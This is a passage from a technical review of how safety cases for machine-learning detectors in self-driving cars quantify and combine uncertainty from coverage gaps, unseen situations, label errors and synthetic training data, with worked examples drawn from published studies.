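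Coverage also weights every combination equally, however common or difficult it is. A dataset that covers 99% of all pairs could lack a pair that occurs in 5% of driving. According to *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023), earlier studies found that how useful coverage is for machine learning depends heavily on the dataset.

The most serious weakness of coverage is that it cannot reveal a condition missing from the list. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing training data with an ontology, a structured description of the concepts in a field. This makes the list more systematic, but the check will still miss anything the ontology omits.

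### Test data built around likely weaknesses

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, take from software testing the idea that a good test is likely to reveal a fault. They choose a measure of data quality, add test images where the dataset falls short on it, and check whether the component's performance drops. If it does, the new images have exposed a weakness. They then repeat the process with another measure, because different measures help find different faults.

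They tried this on a network that marks the pixels belonging to railway track. Its 1,000 test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to all the images, the network's score for overlap with the correct pixels fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. In a second test, artificial snow raised the miss rate of a stop-sign recogniser from 3.3% to 32.6%.

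The results show that almost complete coverage of the chosen labels can hide a large weakness. Because the weather was artificial and Sahu and Carlan did not measure how common such weather is, the results cannot be used to estimate how often the components would fail in real fog or snow.

A falling score is also a poor test of whether an image belongs in the dataset, because images that no camera would produce can lower the score too. Random pixel noise reduced the railway network's score to about 5%. The stop-sign network had a 98% miss rate on images constructed to trigger unusual activity inside it. Sahu and Carlan accept that a team should check whether artificial inputs can occur in operation, and leave open whether synthetic images can replace collected ones. Until the team has checked this, such images can help it decide what to collect next, but they should not contribute to an estimated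 failure rate.

### Situations that nobody has recorded

A team cannot list the situations it has never seen, but it can estimate how common they are. Suppose a fleet records 50,000 encounters and engineers sort them into types. If 120 types appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of operation made up of unseen types is

$$\hat m = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{120}{50{,}000} = 0.24\%$$

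where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ the number of encounters. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses the term "missing probability mass" for the unseen share.

The estimate works because each type seen once would have been new to a team that had recorded all the other encounters. If type $x$ makes up a share $p_x$ of operation, it appears exactly once in $n$ independent encounters with probability $np_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$. Adding this over all types and dividing by $n$ gives

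$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$$

The factor $(1-p_x)^{n-1}$ is the probability that type $x$ is absent from $n-1$ encounters. The sum is therefore the expected unseen share after $n-1$ encounters, which is practically the same as after $n$.

The standard error is approximately $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If $f_2$ is 40, the 95% interval for the unseen share runs from about 0.18% to 0.30%. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) applies the estimate to a clustering algorithm and warns that it can vary considerably in small samples. With 500 encounters, one more type seen once would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate.

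The encounters also have to be independent and come from real operation. If a car passes the same overturned lorry five times in a day, that type is no longer counted as seen only once, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is likely to be too high if someone has added one example of every rare case to the dataset.

The choice of types matters even more. If engineers treated every encounter with a pedestrian as the same type, the estimated unseen share would be zero. If they recorded exact speeds and distances, every encounter would be a new type and the estimate would be 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in motion-sensor recordings. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to each activity's description increased the number of types from 14 to 78, and more of the data then fell into types with few recordings.

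Their main result is that about 95% of operation belongs to types with fewer than five samples, both for wearable sensors and for 275 hospital admissions. This figure depends on how finely they divided the data. They calculated it from the observed share of each type, which assigns zero to any unrecorded type. It is therefore not a Good–Turing estimate of unseen situations.

In a division useful for a safety case, the detector would be about equally likely to fail in any two encounters of the same type. Engineers can check this by splitting a type according to a recorded feature and comparing the failure rates. If they have not recorded reflective clothing, for example, a type could still combine easy and difficult encounters.

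### How much an uncovered share can matter

Let $c$ be the failure rate in the situations that the test data cover, and $m$ the share of operation that they do not cover. In the worst case, the component always fails in the uncovered share, so the total failure rate $p$ satisfies

$$p \leq (1-m)\,c + m$$

Kläs and colleagues use this bound for inputs outside the conditions a component was built for, but it applies equally to untested situations within those conditions. With the 2% miss rate from the weather example and an uncovered share of 1%, the total miss rate could be as high as 2.98%.

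The 1% might consist of the 0.24% in unseen types and 0.76% in types that the fleet has recorded but the test set lacks. The team can cover the 0.76% by labelling those recordings and adding them to the test set. If the miss rate in the covered situations stays at 2%, the bound falls to 2.24%. With an acceptance criterion of 2.5%, this would change the result from a fail to a pass.

With a stricter criterion, the uncovered share alone can decide the result. A safety case that allows a failure rate of 0.1% cannot pass this test while 0.24% of operation is uncovered, even if the component never fails in tested situations. A covered situation with very little data has a similar effect. The CUBICS test, for example, had 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

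In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, the component is meant for public roads in Germany. They assume 0.05% of its use falls outside those conditions, for instance because a driver crosses into France or the authorities redesign the sign. To keep the total miss rate within 0.2%, the component may then miss at most 0.15% of signs in the conditions it was built for. They estimate the share of use outside those conditions partly from fleet records and partly from expert judgement, since statistics alone are usually not enough.

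A system can reduce the uncovered share by recognising when it has left its intended conditions and responding safely. In the same example, cases in which the car is abroad make up half of the uncovered share, and satellite positioning detects 99% of them. This would raise the permitted miss rate from 0.15% to about 0.17%. Kläs and colleagues would not give the same credit to software that looks for unfamiliar images in general, because nobody has a representative sample of such images on which to measure its detection rate.

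Good–Turing reasoning applies to failures as well, so a team can use the types seen once to estimate how often the component fails in unseen types. This is better than assuming that it always fails, which may be far too pessimistic. If the detector fails in 12 of the 120 encounters of types seen once, its estimated failure rate in unseen types is about 10%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. Unseen types would then add about 0.02 percentage points to the total failure rate, compared with 0.24 if the detector always failed in them. The estimate is valid only if the detector was not trained on those 120 encounters, so the team has to keep some of its rarest recordings out of the training data.

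## Combining the uncertainties in the safety argument

A developer may have several figures for one detector: a recall with its interval, a label error rate, and an estimate of how much of real operation the data leave out. To support a safety claim, the developer must combine them into one conclusion. Engineers can split a numerical safety target among the sources of error, or add up failure probabilities over small regions of the input space. Both calculations give a failure rate, which engineers can check against later operation. Trust discounting and Bayesian networks instead give a degree of confidence, which is much harder to check.

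### Discounting a measurement for doubts about it

Trust discounting combines two subjective-logic opinions. One, $(b, d, u)$, describes the measurement. The other, $(b_T, d_T, u_T)$, describes how far the measurement deserves trust. The discounted opinion is

$$b' = b_T\,b, \qquad d' = b_T\,d, \qquad u' = d_T + u_T + b_T\,u$$

Belief and disbelief shrink by the same factor, and whatever they lose becomes uncertainty.

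Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied this to the network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs. They first discounted its recall for poor calibration, a mismatch between the network's confidence scores and how often it is right. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability the network gave to "construction sign" and the correct value of 1. The squared differences added up to 2.148, and dividing by 482 (480 images plus the prior weight of 2) gives a disbelief of 0.0045. They then discounted for the dataset's coverage of combinations of conditions, trying values from 99.999% down to 90% because they had not measured it.

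Two of the printed numbers are wrong. The paper gives 0.956 to 0.991 as the 95% interval for the undiscounted recall, but this is the 99% interval. The paper also puts the uncertainty about calibration at 0.0002, while its own formula, 2/482, gives 0.004. The first slip makes the intervals too wide and the second makes them too narrow. With both corrected, the results are:

| Doubts included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | 95% interval for recall | Equivalent number of test images |
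|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.962–0.989 | 480 |
| Calibration | 0.967 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.943–0.992 | 155 |
| Calibration and 99% coverage | 0.957 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.923–0.994 | 87 |
| Calibration and 90% coverage | 0.870 | 0.019 | 0.111 | 0.77–0.996 | 16 |

Herd and Burton conclude that a cautious estimate of recall is at most 94%, not 98%. That conclusion still holds after the corrections, because the lower limit after calibration is 0.943 and any gap in coverage reduces it further.

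The Brier score is a weaker foundation. When the network misses a construction sign, it has given some other class a higher probability, so "construction sign" received less than one half and the squared difference is more than 0.25. Ten misses should therefore add more than 2.5 to the sum, but the reported sum is 2.148. If the network was completely confident in all ten mistakes, the sum would be about 10 and the lower limit would fall to 0.91. The ten misses would also count twice, once against recall and once against calibration.

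As the last column of the table shows, discounting has the same effect as throwing away test images. It never changes the ratio of belief to disbelief, so it adds no failures. With 90% coverage, even a test of a million images would count as no more than 18 images.

The discounted interval can be too harsh or too lenient because coverage ignores how often each combination occurs in real operation. Suppose the missing combinations make up 10% of operation, and the network misses every sign there. Recall would still be at least 0.9 × 0.962, or 0.87, well above the 0.77 in the table. If the missing combinations make up 40% of operation, recall could be as low as 0.58.

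Herd and Burton acknowledge this limit. They describe the result as a measure of "subjective trust" and want experiments to show how well it captures the real statistical uncertainty. Until then, the method is useful for comparing how much different doubts matter. An assessor should not read 0.943 as a lower bound that the true recall will exceed with a known probability.

### Splitting a numerical safety target

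Kläs and colleagues avoid this difficulty by expressing every doubt as a share of failures. The earlier sections used parts of their stop-sign example, in which the component may miss at most 0.2% of signs without warning. Their full calculation also gives credit for a monitor that flags doubtful outputs during operation. It combines five quantities:

- $q$, the upper limit on the failure rate from testing
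- $\ell$, the share of wrong labels in the test data
- $o$, the share of use outside the intended conditions
- $g$, the share of failures that the monitor flags
- $h$, the share of outside use that the system recognises

The probability $p$ of an unflagged failure then satisfies

$$p \;\leq\; (q + \ell)(1 - o - g) + o(1 - h)$$

In the example, a monitor flagged 85 of about 200 failures (43%), but Kläs and colleagues use 30%, the lower limit at 99.99% confidence. The table shows the highest value of $q$ that still meets the 0.2% target as more factors are added to the argument.

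| Factors in the argument | Perfect labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also 0.05% of use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also a monitor that flags 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also satellite positioning that detects driving abroad | 0.25% | 0.15% |

A developer can use such a table to see which improvements would help most. Correcting the labels relaxes the requirement by 0.1 percentage points, about as much as adding both the monitor and satellite positioning.

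However, the bottom right figure is too generous. The formula assumes that the monitor also flags 30% of the failures hidden by wrong labels. Nobody can measure that share, because the test did not count those failures. If the monitor flags none of them, a component with $q$ = 0.15% fails without warning in 0.23% of cases, which exceeds the target. To meet the target in that case, $q$ can be at most about 0.11%.

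It is also harder to show that a monitor works when the component rarely fails, because testing produces fewer failures for the monitor to flag. If the test had produced only 20 failures and the monitor had flagged 9 of them, the lower limit would be 11% instead of 30%.

Combining limits can also lower the confidence level. If three limits each hold with 99.99% confidence, all three hold together with at least 99.97% confidence, so the loss is negligible here. Three limits at 95% guarantee only 85% confidence that all three hold. A team that wants 95% confidence in the final result can set each limit at about 98.3%.

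Experts may misjudge the share of outside use, $o$, but because $o$ is a frequency, anyone can test how much an error matters. If $o$ is 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the permitted $q$ in the second row falls from 0.15% to 0.10% when all labels are correct, and to zero when 0.1% of labels are wrong.

### Adding up failures over small regions

The weather example weighted three miss rates by how often each kind of weather occurs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same sum, but with regions of the input space so small that all inputs in one region should have the same correct label. If $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong, the overall failure probability is

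$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate $\mathrm{Op}_i$ by fitting a smooth density to data from operation.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Add up the products and combine the variances of all the estimates.

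The method uses more information than an ordinary test, because it also checks inputs close to the recorded ones. Dong and colleagues tried it on a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility, which uses points in a square, and on two similar artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
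| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

The differences between the columns are a reason for caution. The method assumes that the data represent real operation. If the test data do too, their error rate directly estimates the same probability, yet it is up to ten times as high. A likely reason is that where a cell contains no labelled data, Dong and colleagues treat the label the classifier gives most often there as the correct one. A cell in which the classifier is always wrong then counts as free of failures. This would explain why the gap is largest for sparse data, where more cells are empty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that regions of very poor performance break their assumption and suggest paying people to label more cells.

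The upper limits in the paper are doubtful as well. For the Siemens challenge, the 97.5% limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the number listed as the variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Taking the square root would raise the limit to 0.88%. If the listed numbers are standard deviations, the printed limits are correct. Either way, the limit is less than half the error rate on the test data.

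The method also assumes that errors in the cell estimates are independent. The Siemens example has 62,500 cells. If the cells had equal weight and each estimate had an independent error of 50%, the total would be off by only about 0.2%, because the errors would mostly cancel. If one wrong assumption shifted every estimate by 50% in the same direction, the total would be off by 50%.

Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the density there, and test a random sample of small regions around images. They used this method to compare ordinary training with adversarial training, which includes deliberately disturbed images. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for a simulated underwater inspection robot that had to recognise six objects. For a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic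 signs, however, it reduced the average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimates suggested that it might do more harm than good.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training also lowered the estimated failure probability, but errors on ordinary test images rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. The estimate assumes that every disturbance within a small distance of an image is equally likely. If a camera rarely produces such disturbances, a team relying on this estimate would choose the network that makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Before using the estimate, the team has to show that the disturbances resemble real variation in light, noise or blur.

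### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show what each statement depends on. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements that point to it. When someone enters a known fact, such as "it is raining", the probabilities of the other statements are recalculated using the rules of probability.

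Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built such networks for a car that parks itself. The car must not hit a pedestrian unless it is standing still. They began with a fault tree, which traces a collision back to its possible causes, and turned each event into a node. They then added nodes for the completeness of the data, the uncertainty of the model and the adequacy of testing. Experts set the initial probabilities, which simulations can later refine. In a driving simulator, the network took in the weather, the type of road and the car's speed, and produced a confidence score as conditions changed. (Updating a safety case during operation is a separate subject.)

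The study shows that the calculation runs, but it does not compare the scores with how often the detector failed. The team could easily do this in a simulator by grouping the scenes by score and checking whether the detector succeeded in about 80% of those that scored 0.8.

Some of the inputs are also weak. The study measures the completeness of a dataset by dividing the number of samples showing relevant scenarios by the total, so a dataset of 100,000 samples of one relevant scenario would score 100%. The probability tables can also become very large. The study uses three levels each of rain, snow and speed, five each of fog and outside light, and two of vehicle lighting, so a statement that depended directly on all six would need a table with 1,350 rows. Intermediate nodes reduce this number, but experts still have to supply many probabilities for which they have no data.

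The main advantage of a network is that it can represent a shared cause. Suppose a road test has a 5% chance of being misleading and a simulation has a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the probability that both are misleading is 0.5%. But if the engineers built both from the same recordings, and there is a 4% chance that these are unrepresentative and make both misleading, the probability is about 4.1%, eight times as high. A network with a node for the recordings gives the right probability, but its builders have to think of including that node.

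### The case against a confidence figure for the whole argument

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief theories such as the one behind subjective logic, and one used weighted averages. They first reproduced each method's published example where they could, then changed it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example to change and one had an unsuitable example.

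In some counterexamples, strong evidence masks missing or unfavourable evidence. In others, the result depends on arbitrary choices about how broadly to define a hazard. For example, suppose an argument covers 21 hazards, with 99% confidence that the developer has controlled each of 20 and no evidence about the last. The average confidence is 94%, which looks reassuring. If the engineers merge the 20 hazards into five broader ones, the average falls to 82.5%, although the car has not changed.

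Only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support, and it was weak. For one, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about one step on a five-point scale, which was about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. For the other, the evidence was opinion rather than measurement, with 13 of 21 safety experts agreeing after a presentation that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that such methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for putting a critical system into service.

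Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, accept this criticism and point to a qualitative alternative, building confidence by identifying and removing sources of doubt. Burton and Herd later explain why counting the doubts removed does not give a probability of being right. For example, resolving three out of five doubts does not mean that confidence should be 60%.

The objection does not apply equally to all four methods. The decomposed target and the sum over cells put a probability inside the claim, such as "the component misses at most 0.2% of signs". If such a claim is wrong, a fleet's records can show it. A figure of 94% for a whole argument describes how strongly somebody believes it, and one vehicle programme cannot show whether 94% was right. The objection applies more strongly to trust discounting, because one of the nine methods with counterexamples combined opinions of the same kind.

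### Assurance 2.0: resolving doubts before counting them

Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, adds side claims and defeaters to the familiar claims, arguments and evidence. A side claim states a condition that an argument step needs, for example that two kinds of test are independent. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a defeater as a doubt or objection that challenges a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The original manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends that developers keep a record of defeaters and how they were handled in the safety case, even after the defeaters have been answered.

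For the construction-sign network, one defeater might be that several test images show the same physical sign. The developer can resolve it by counting signs instead of images and recalculating the interval. Another might be that the test data contain no snow-covered signs. The developer can collect images of them or exclude snow from the permitted conditions. A third might be that the authorities will change the sign's design. The developer may accept this as a residual doubt, but only with reasons to think the risk is negligible.

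Evidence also has to discriminate between a true claim and a false one. A measure from I. J. Good, of the Good–Turing estimate, compares how probable the evidence $E$ is in the two cases:

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

Suppose a good detector misses 0.5% of signs and an unacceptable one misses 5%. On a test of 59 independent images, the good detector has a 74% chance of missing no signs, and the unacceptable one has a 5% chance. A test with no misses is useful evidence because it is about 15 times as likely with the good detector. A test that both detectors would almost certainly pass would provide very little evidence, however many images it contained.

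Numbers come last. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that assessors should first check the logic, then look for defeaters, and only then estimate confidence in what remains. They no longer recommend their own earlier rules, which multiplied the confidence in all claims or added up the doubts, as a general method. An argument with 50 independent claims at 99% each would get 61% from the first rule and 50% from the second, whatever its structure. Their new rules depend on how the supporting claims relate to each other:

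| Relation between the supporting claims | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent kinds of evidence for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| Evidence for the same conclusion that may overlap | Take the highest confidence | 95% and 90% give 95% |
| Separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards | Average, weighted by share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, give 90.5% |
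| Successive steps that must all work | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts if the steps may be related | 95% and 90% give 85.5%, or 85% |

The same two figures, 95% and 90%, can therefore give anything from 85% to 99.5%. How the claims relate matters more than the precise figures, and engineers cannot determine that with a formula.

### Does this answer the objection?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words, like numbers, can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure. They concede that the use of numbers did harm in the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on calculated risks while engineers worried about how seals would behave in the cold.

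They also state that the counterexamples found by Graydon and Holloway do not affect their method. For the invented argument with 21 hazards, this is true only because of the order of the steps. With equal weights, their averaging rule also gives 94%, but the logical check comes first and rejects the argument because one hazard has no evidence, so nobody should calculate the average. This protection is weaker if evidence exists but is poor. With 50% confidence about the last hazard, the average is 97%. Assessors therefore need a minimum level of evidence for each hazard, set before anyone calculates an average.

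The treatment of side claims can also make extra evidence appear to lower confidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if they are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a 90% confidence in the side claim that the two are independent and sufficient, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The multiplication assumes that no support remains if the side claim is false. If only independence is in doubt, the 95% from testing would remain, and the correct result is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

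These problems matter less if the figures only guide the assessors' attention. According to slides from the research institute SRI, titled *confidence measures*, the method uses probabilistic doubt to help assessors keep track of weak and strong parts of an argument and compare arguments for systems that need different levels of assurance, not to make overall decisions. Even this limited use may not justify the work, since *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems and left open whether its probabilities are worth the effort. It also notes that, in a study of 19 practitioners, at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence.

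The qualitative part also has weaknesses. Assurance 2.0 requires that no credible new information would change the conclusion, but for a detector on open roads, somebody can usually imagine such information. Even a complete record of resolved doubts omits those that nobody raised. Still, unlike a figure of 94%, the record gives an assessor something specific to challenge.

### What may be multiplied

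Frequencies can be multiplied if each one applies to the cases left by the one before. Suppose a car meets two construction signs per 100 miles, misses 2% of them, and has a monitor that fails to flag 70% of the misses. The car then misses a sign without the monitor flagging it 0.028 times per 100 miles, or about once in 3,600 miles. This calculation is valid only if the team measured the 2% on signs like those the car meets, and the 70% on actual misses rather than ordinary images.

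The team may multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, or its doubts about separate pieces of evidence, only if it has positive grounds for independence, such as different sensors, different data and different developers. Without such grounds, the chance that both fail can be as high as the smaller of the two probabilities, and the safety case should use that figure. The team can use an expert's estimate of a frequency, such as the share of driving abroad, as a cautious upper limit in the calculation if it also shows how the result changes when the estimate is wrong.

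Other parts of the argument should remain reasoned judgements, such as whether the list of hazards is complete, whether simulated rain resembles real rain, whether the test images represent the intended roads, and whether two kinds of evidence are independent. An assessor can assign a probability to such a judgement to see how much it matters, but should still state the judgement separately and not just multiply its probability into an overall figure.

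Suppose a test gives 95% confidence that a detector meets its target, provided that the test images are representative, and the assessor is 90% sure that they are. If unrepresentative images would leave no support for the claim, multiplying the two figures gives 85.5% confidence in it. A much larger test could raise the 95% to 99.9%, but the product would rise only to 89.9%. A developer who sees only the 85.5% may run more tests. If the safety case reports the 95% and explains the doubt about the images separately, the developer can see the need to examine how the images were chosen.

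## Choosing between datasets by expected harm and the value of more information

A developer who finds that the images are the weak part of a safety argument has to decide which images to collect next. The rule in decision theory is to pick the dataset with the lowest expected harm, given the team's beliefs about what it does not know. The same calculation gives the value of finding out more before choosing.

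### The parts of the decision

The team lists its options $a$ (the datasets it could build) and the possible states of the world $\theta$. It assigns a harm $H(a,\theta)$ to each pair and a probability $\pi(\theta)$ to each state. It then chooses the option with the least expected harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,H(a,\theta)$$

Field and Darling's loss has two parts, the cost of taking an action and the penalty if the action is wrong. For a dataset, the cost is the price of collecting and labelling it, and the penalty is the harm caused when the detector trained on it fails. They note that expected loss is a common basis for decisions but not the only one. Rules based on regret or robustness, for example, suit parties who cannot agree on the probabilities.

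The following example is invented. A team can afford one of three training datasets for a pedestrian detector:

- Dataset A samples ordinary driving, so it contains very little fog.
- Dataset B replaces some of those images with extra real images of fog.
- Dataset C instead adds synthetic fog to clear images.

The team does not know whether 0.1% or 2% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, or whether training on synthetic fog will transfer to real fog.

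| Dataset | Miss rate, clear | Miss rate, fog | Misses per million encounters, 0.1% fog | Misses per million encounters, 2% fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 40% | 10,390 | 17,800 | 14,095 |
| B | 1.1% | 15% | 11,139 | 13,780 | 12,460 |
| C, if it transfers | 1.02% | 10% | 10,290 | 11,996 | 11,143 |
| C, if it does not | 1.02% | 45% | 10,640 | 18,996 | 14,818 |

For example, the figure for dataset A with 2% fog is 980,000 × 1.0% + 20,000 × 40% = 17,800. The last column is calculated with a probability of one half for each fog share.

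If fog makes up 0.1% of encounters, A detects 98.96% of pedestrians and B detects 98.89%, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy would choose A. A misses 749 fewer pedestrians per million than B if fog is that rare, but 4,020 more if fog is common. A is better than B only if fog makes up less than about 0.4% of encounters.

With even odds on transfer as well, C averages 12,980 misses and B is the best choice at 12,460. If $t$ is the probability of transfer, C is better than B when

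$$11{,}143\,t + 14{,}818\,(1-t) < 12{,}460$$

which holds when $t$ is above about 64%. Two people who put the chance of transfer at 30% and 60% therefore disagree without any effect on the decision.

### Predicting miss rates with learning curves

The table treats the miss rates as known, but the team has to choose before it has collected the images. A learning curve predicts how performance changes with the size of the training set. The team trains the detector on several small subsets of its current data, fits a curve to the results, and extends the curve to larger sizes. A common choice is a power law, in which the miss rate after training on $n$ images is

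$$m(n) = c\,n^{-\alpha} + m_0$$

Here $m_0$ is a floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower.

Small errors in such a curve can cause large errors in the estimate of how much data is needed. Suppose that 1,000 fog images give a miss rate of 40%, the team wants 15%, and the floor is zero. The team needs about 7,100 images if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but about 26,000 if $\alpha$ is 0.3. To tell which value is right, it could train on only 500 of its images, which would give a miss rate of 57% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 49% if it is 0.3. But a test on 100 pedestrians in fog has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the team could easily choose the wrong curve.

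Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier needed 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Four types of curve, fitted to results from up to 600,000 images, predicted the accuracy at 900,000 with errors of 1% to 6%, but their estimates of the number of images needed to reach 67% were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000.

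The curve that predicts accuracy best may also give a poor estimate of how much data to collect. When Lucas and colleagues started from 125,000 images, an arctangent curve had the smallest prediction error, but a team following it would have collected about 4.5 million images in the first round. They recommend collecting in up to five rounds, refitting the curve after each one, and aiming slightly above the target. In their simulations, teams using this approach usually collected one to two times the minimum needed.

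Later work replaces the single estimate with a distribution. Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, use a Gaussian process, which gives a range of likely accuracies at each size. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, refit the curve many times to resampled results. This gives a probability $F(q)$ that $q$ images will be enough. If each image costs $c$, the team already has $q_0$ images, and missing the target costs $P$, a team with one round left minimises

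$$c\,(q-q_0) + P\,(1-F(q))$$

A developer should keep adding images as long as the next one reduces the expected penalty by more than it costs. For example, if an image costs \$1 and missing the target costs \$1 million, an image is worth buying if it raises the chance of meeting the target by more than one in a million. Compared with extrapolating a learning curve, this method on average roughly halved the chance of missing the target.

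All these methods assume that error falls steadily as data are added. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this in *LCDB 1.1* on hundreds of tabular datasets and found that about 14% of learning curves clearly did not fit, rising to 28% for a simple type of neural network. In some of these curves the error increased with more data, and in others it suddenly dropped. These datasets are much smaller than those used for driving, where the trend looks steadier. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors at the driverless-car company Waymo on up to about 50 million driving examples, and more data lowered the error for every size of model. But the gains shrank faster than a simple scaling law would predict, which Li and colleagues attribute to imperfect automatic labels and repetition in driving data.

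A curve for average performance cannot show whether the next thousand images should contain fog. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore fit a separate curve for each group $i$ of driving clips:

$$\Delta U_i(n) = a_i\,(1 - e^{-n/\tau_i})$$

This is the expected gain in the driving score from adding $n$ clips of that group. The largest possible gain is $a_i$, and $\tau_i$ determines how quickly the gain levels off. The method estimates both from small pilot runs, then repeatedly adds a clip from whichever group has the largest expected next gain. It reached the same scores as simpler selection methods with up to about 80% less added data.

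A team could use this procedure with expected harm in place of the driving score. They would need a separate group for fog, because the main experiments grouped clips by city. The method adds the gains from different groups as if they were independent. This could overstate the benefit of collecting both fog and heavy rain images if training on either improves detection in low contrast.

### Whether synthetic fog helps in real fog

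Synthetic images are cheap and come with labels, so the case for using them depends largely on how likely the training is to transfer to real images. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review cases in which adding simulated images to a small set of real ones improved detection. They also describe the performance gap that can appear when a detector trained on synthetic images is used on real ones.

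The closest evidence to dataset C comes from Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. They added physically modelled fog to 270,000 images from Waymo, trained a detector on them, and tested it on 1,140 real foggy images from another collection. The scores are mean average precision out of 100:

| Training images | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
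| Clear weather only | 26.4 | 6.5 |
| Synthetic fog, one density | 31.9 | 6.3 |
| Synthetic fog, five densities | 31.9 | 5.9 |

Training on synthetic fog improved detection only in synthetic fog. The low scores in the last column partly reflect a change of camera and country, but this change affects all three rows. People judged the synthetic fog more realistic than an older method's in 93% of comparisons, yet it gave no measurable advantage in detection.

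Mohamed and Huang then trained the detectors further on the real foggy images, keeping some back for testing. A detector trained without synthetic fog scored 25.5. Those first trained on synthetic fog scored 23.6 to 24.9 with the usual settings, and 25.7 to 26.7 with a learning rate ten times higher. This small gain may be overstated, because they compared learning rates on the test images and kept the default rate for the detector trained without synthetic fog. In a separate comparison, starting from foggy versions of the KITTI street scenes gave 25.9 to 27.9, but the results varied widely between training runs.

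*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a study from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives a more favourable result. It used a generative model to turn real driving clips into versions with fog, rain or darkness, and trained on the real and generated clips together. The table shows average precision for vehicles in fog, out of 100, from a single camera:

| Real clips | Real only | With an equal number of generated clips |
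|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| 20,000 | 41.8 | 44.2 |

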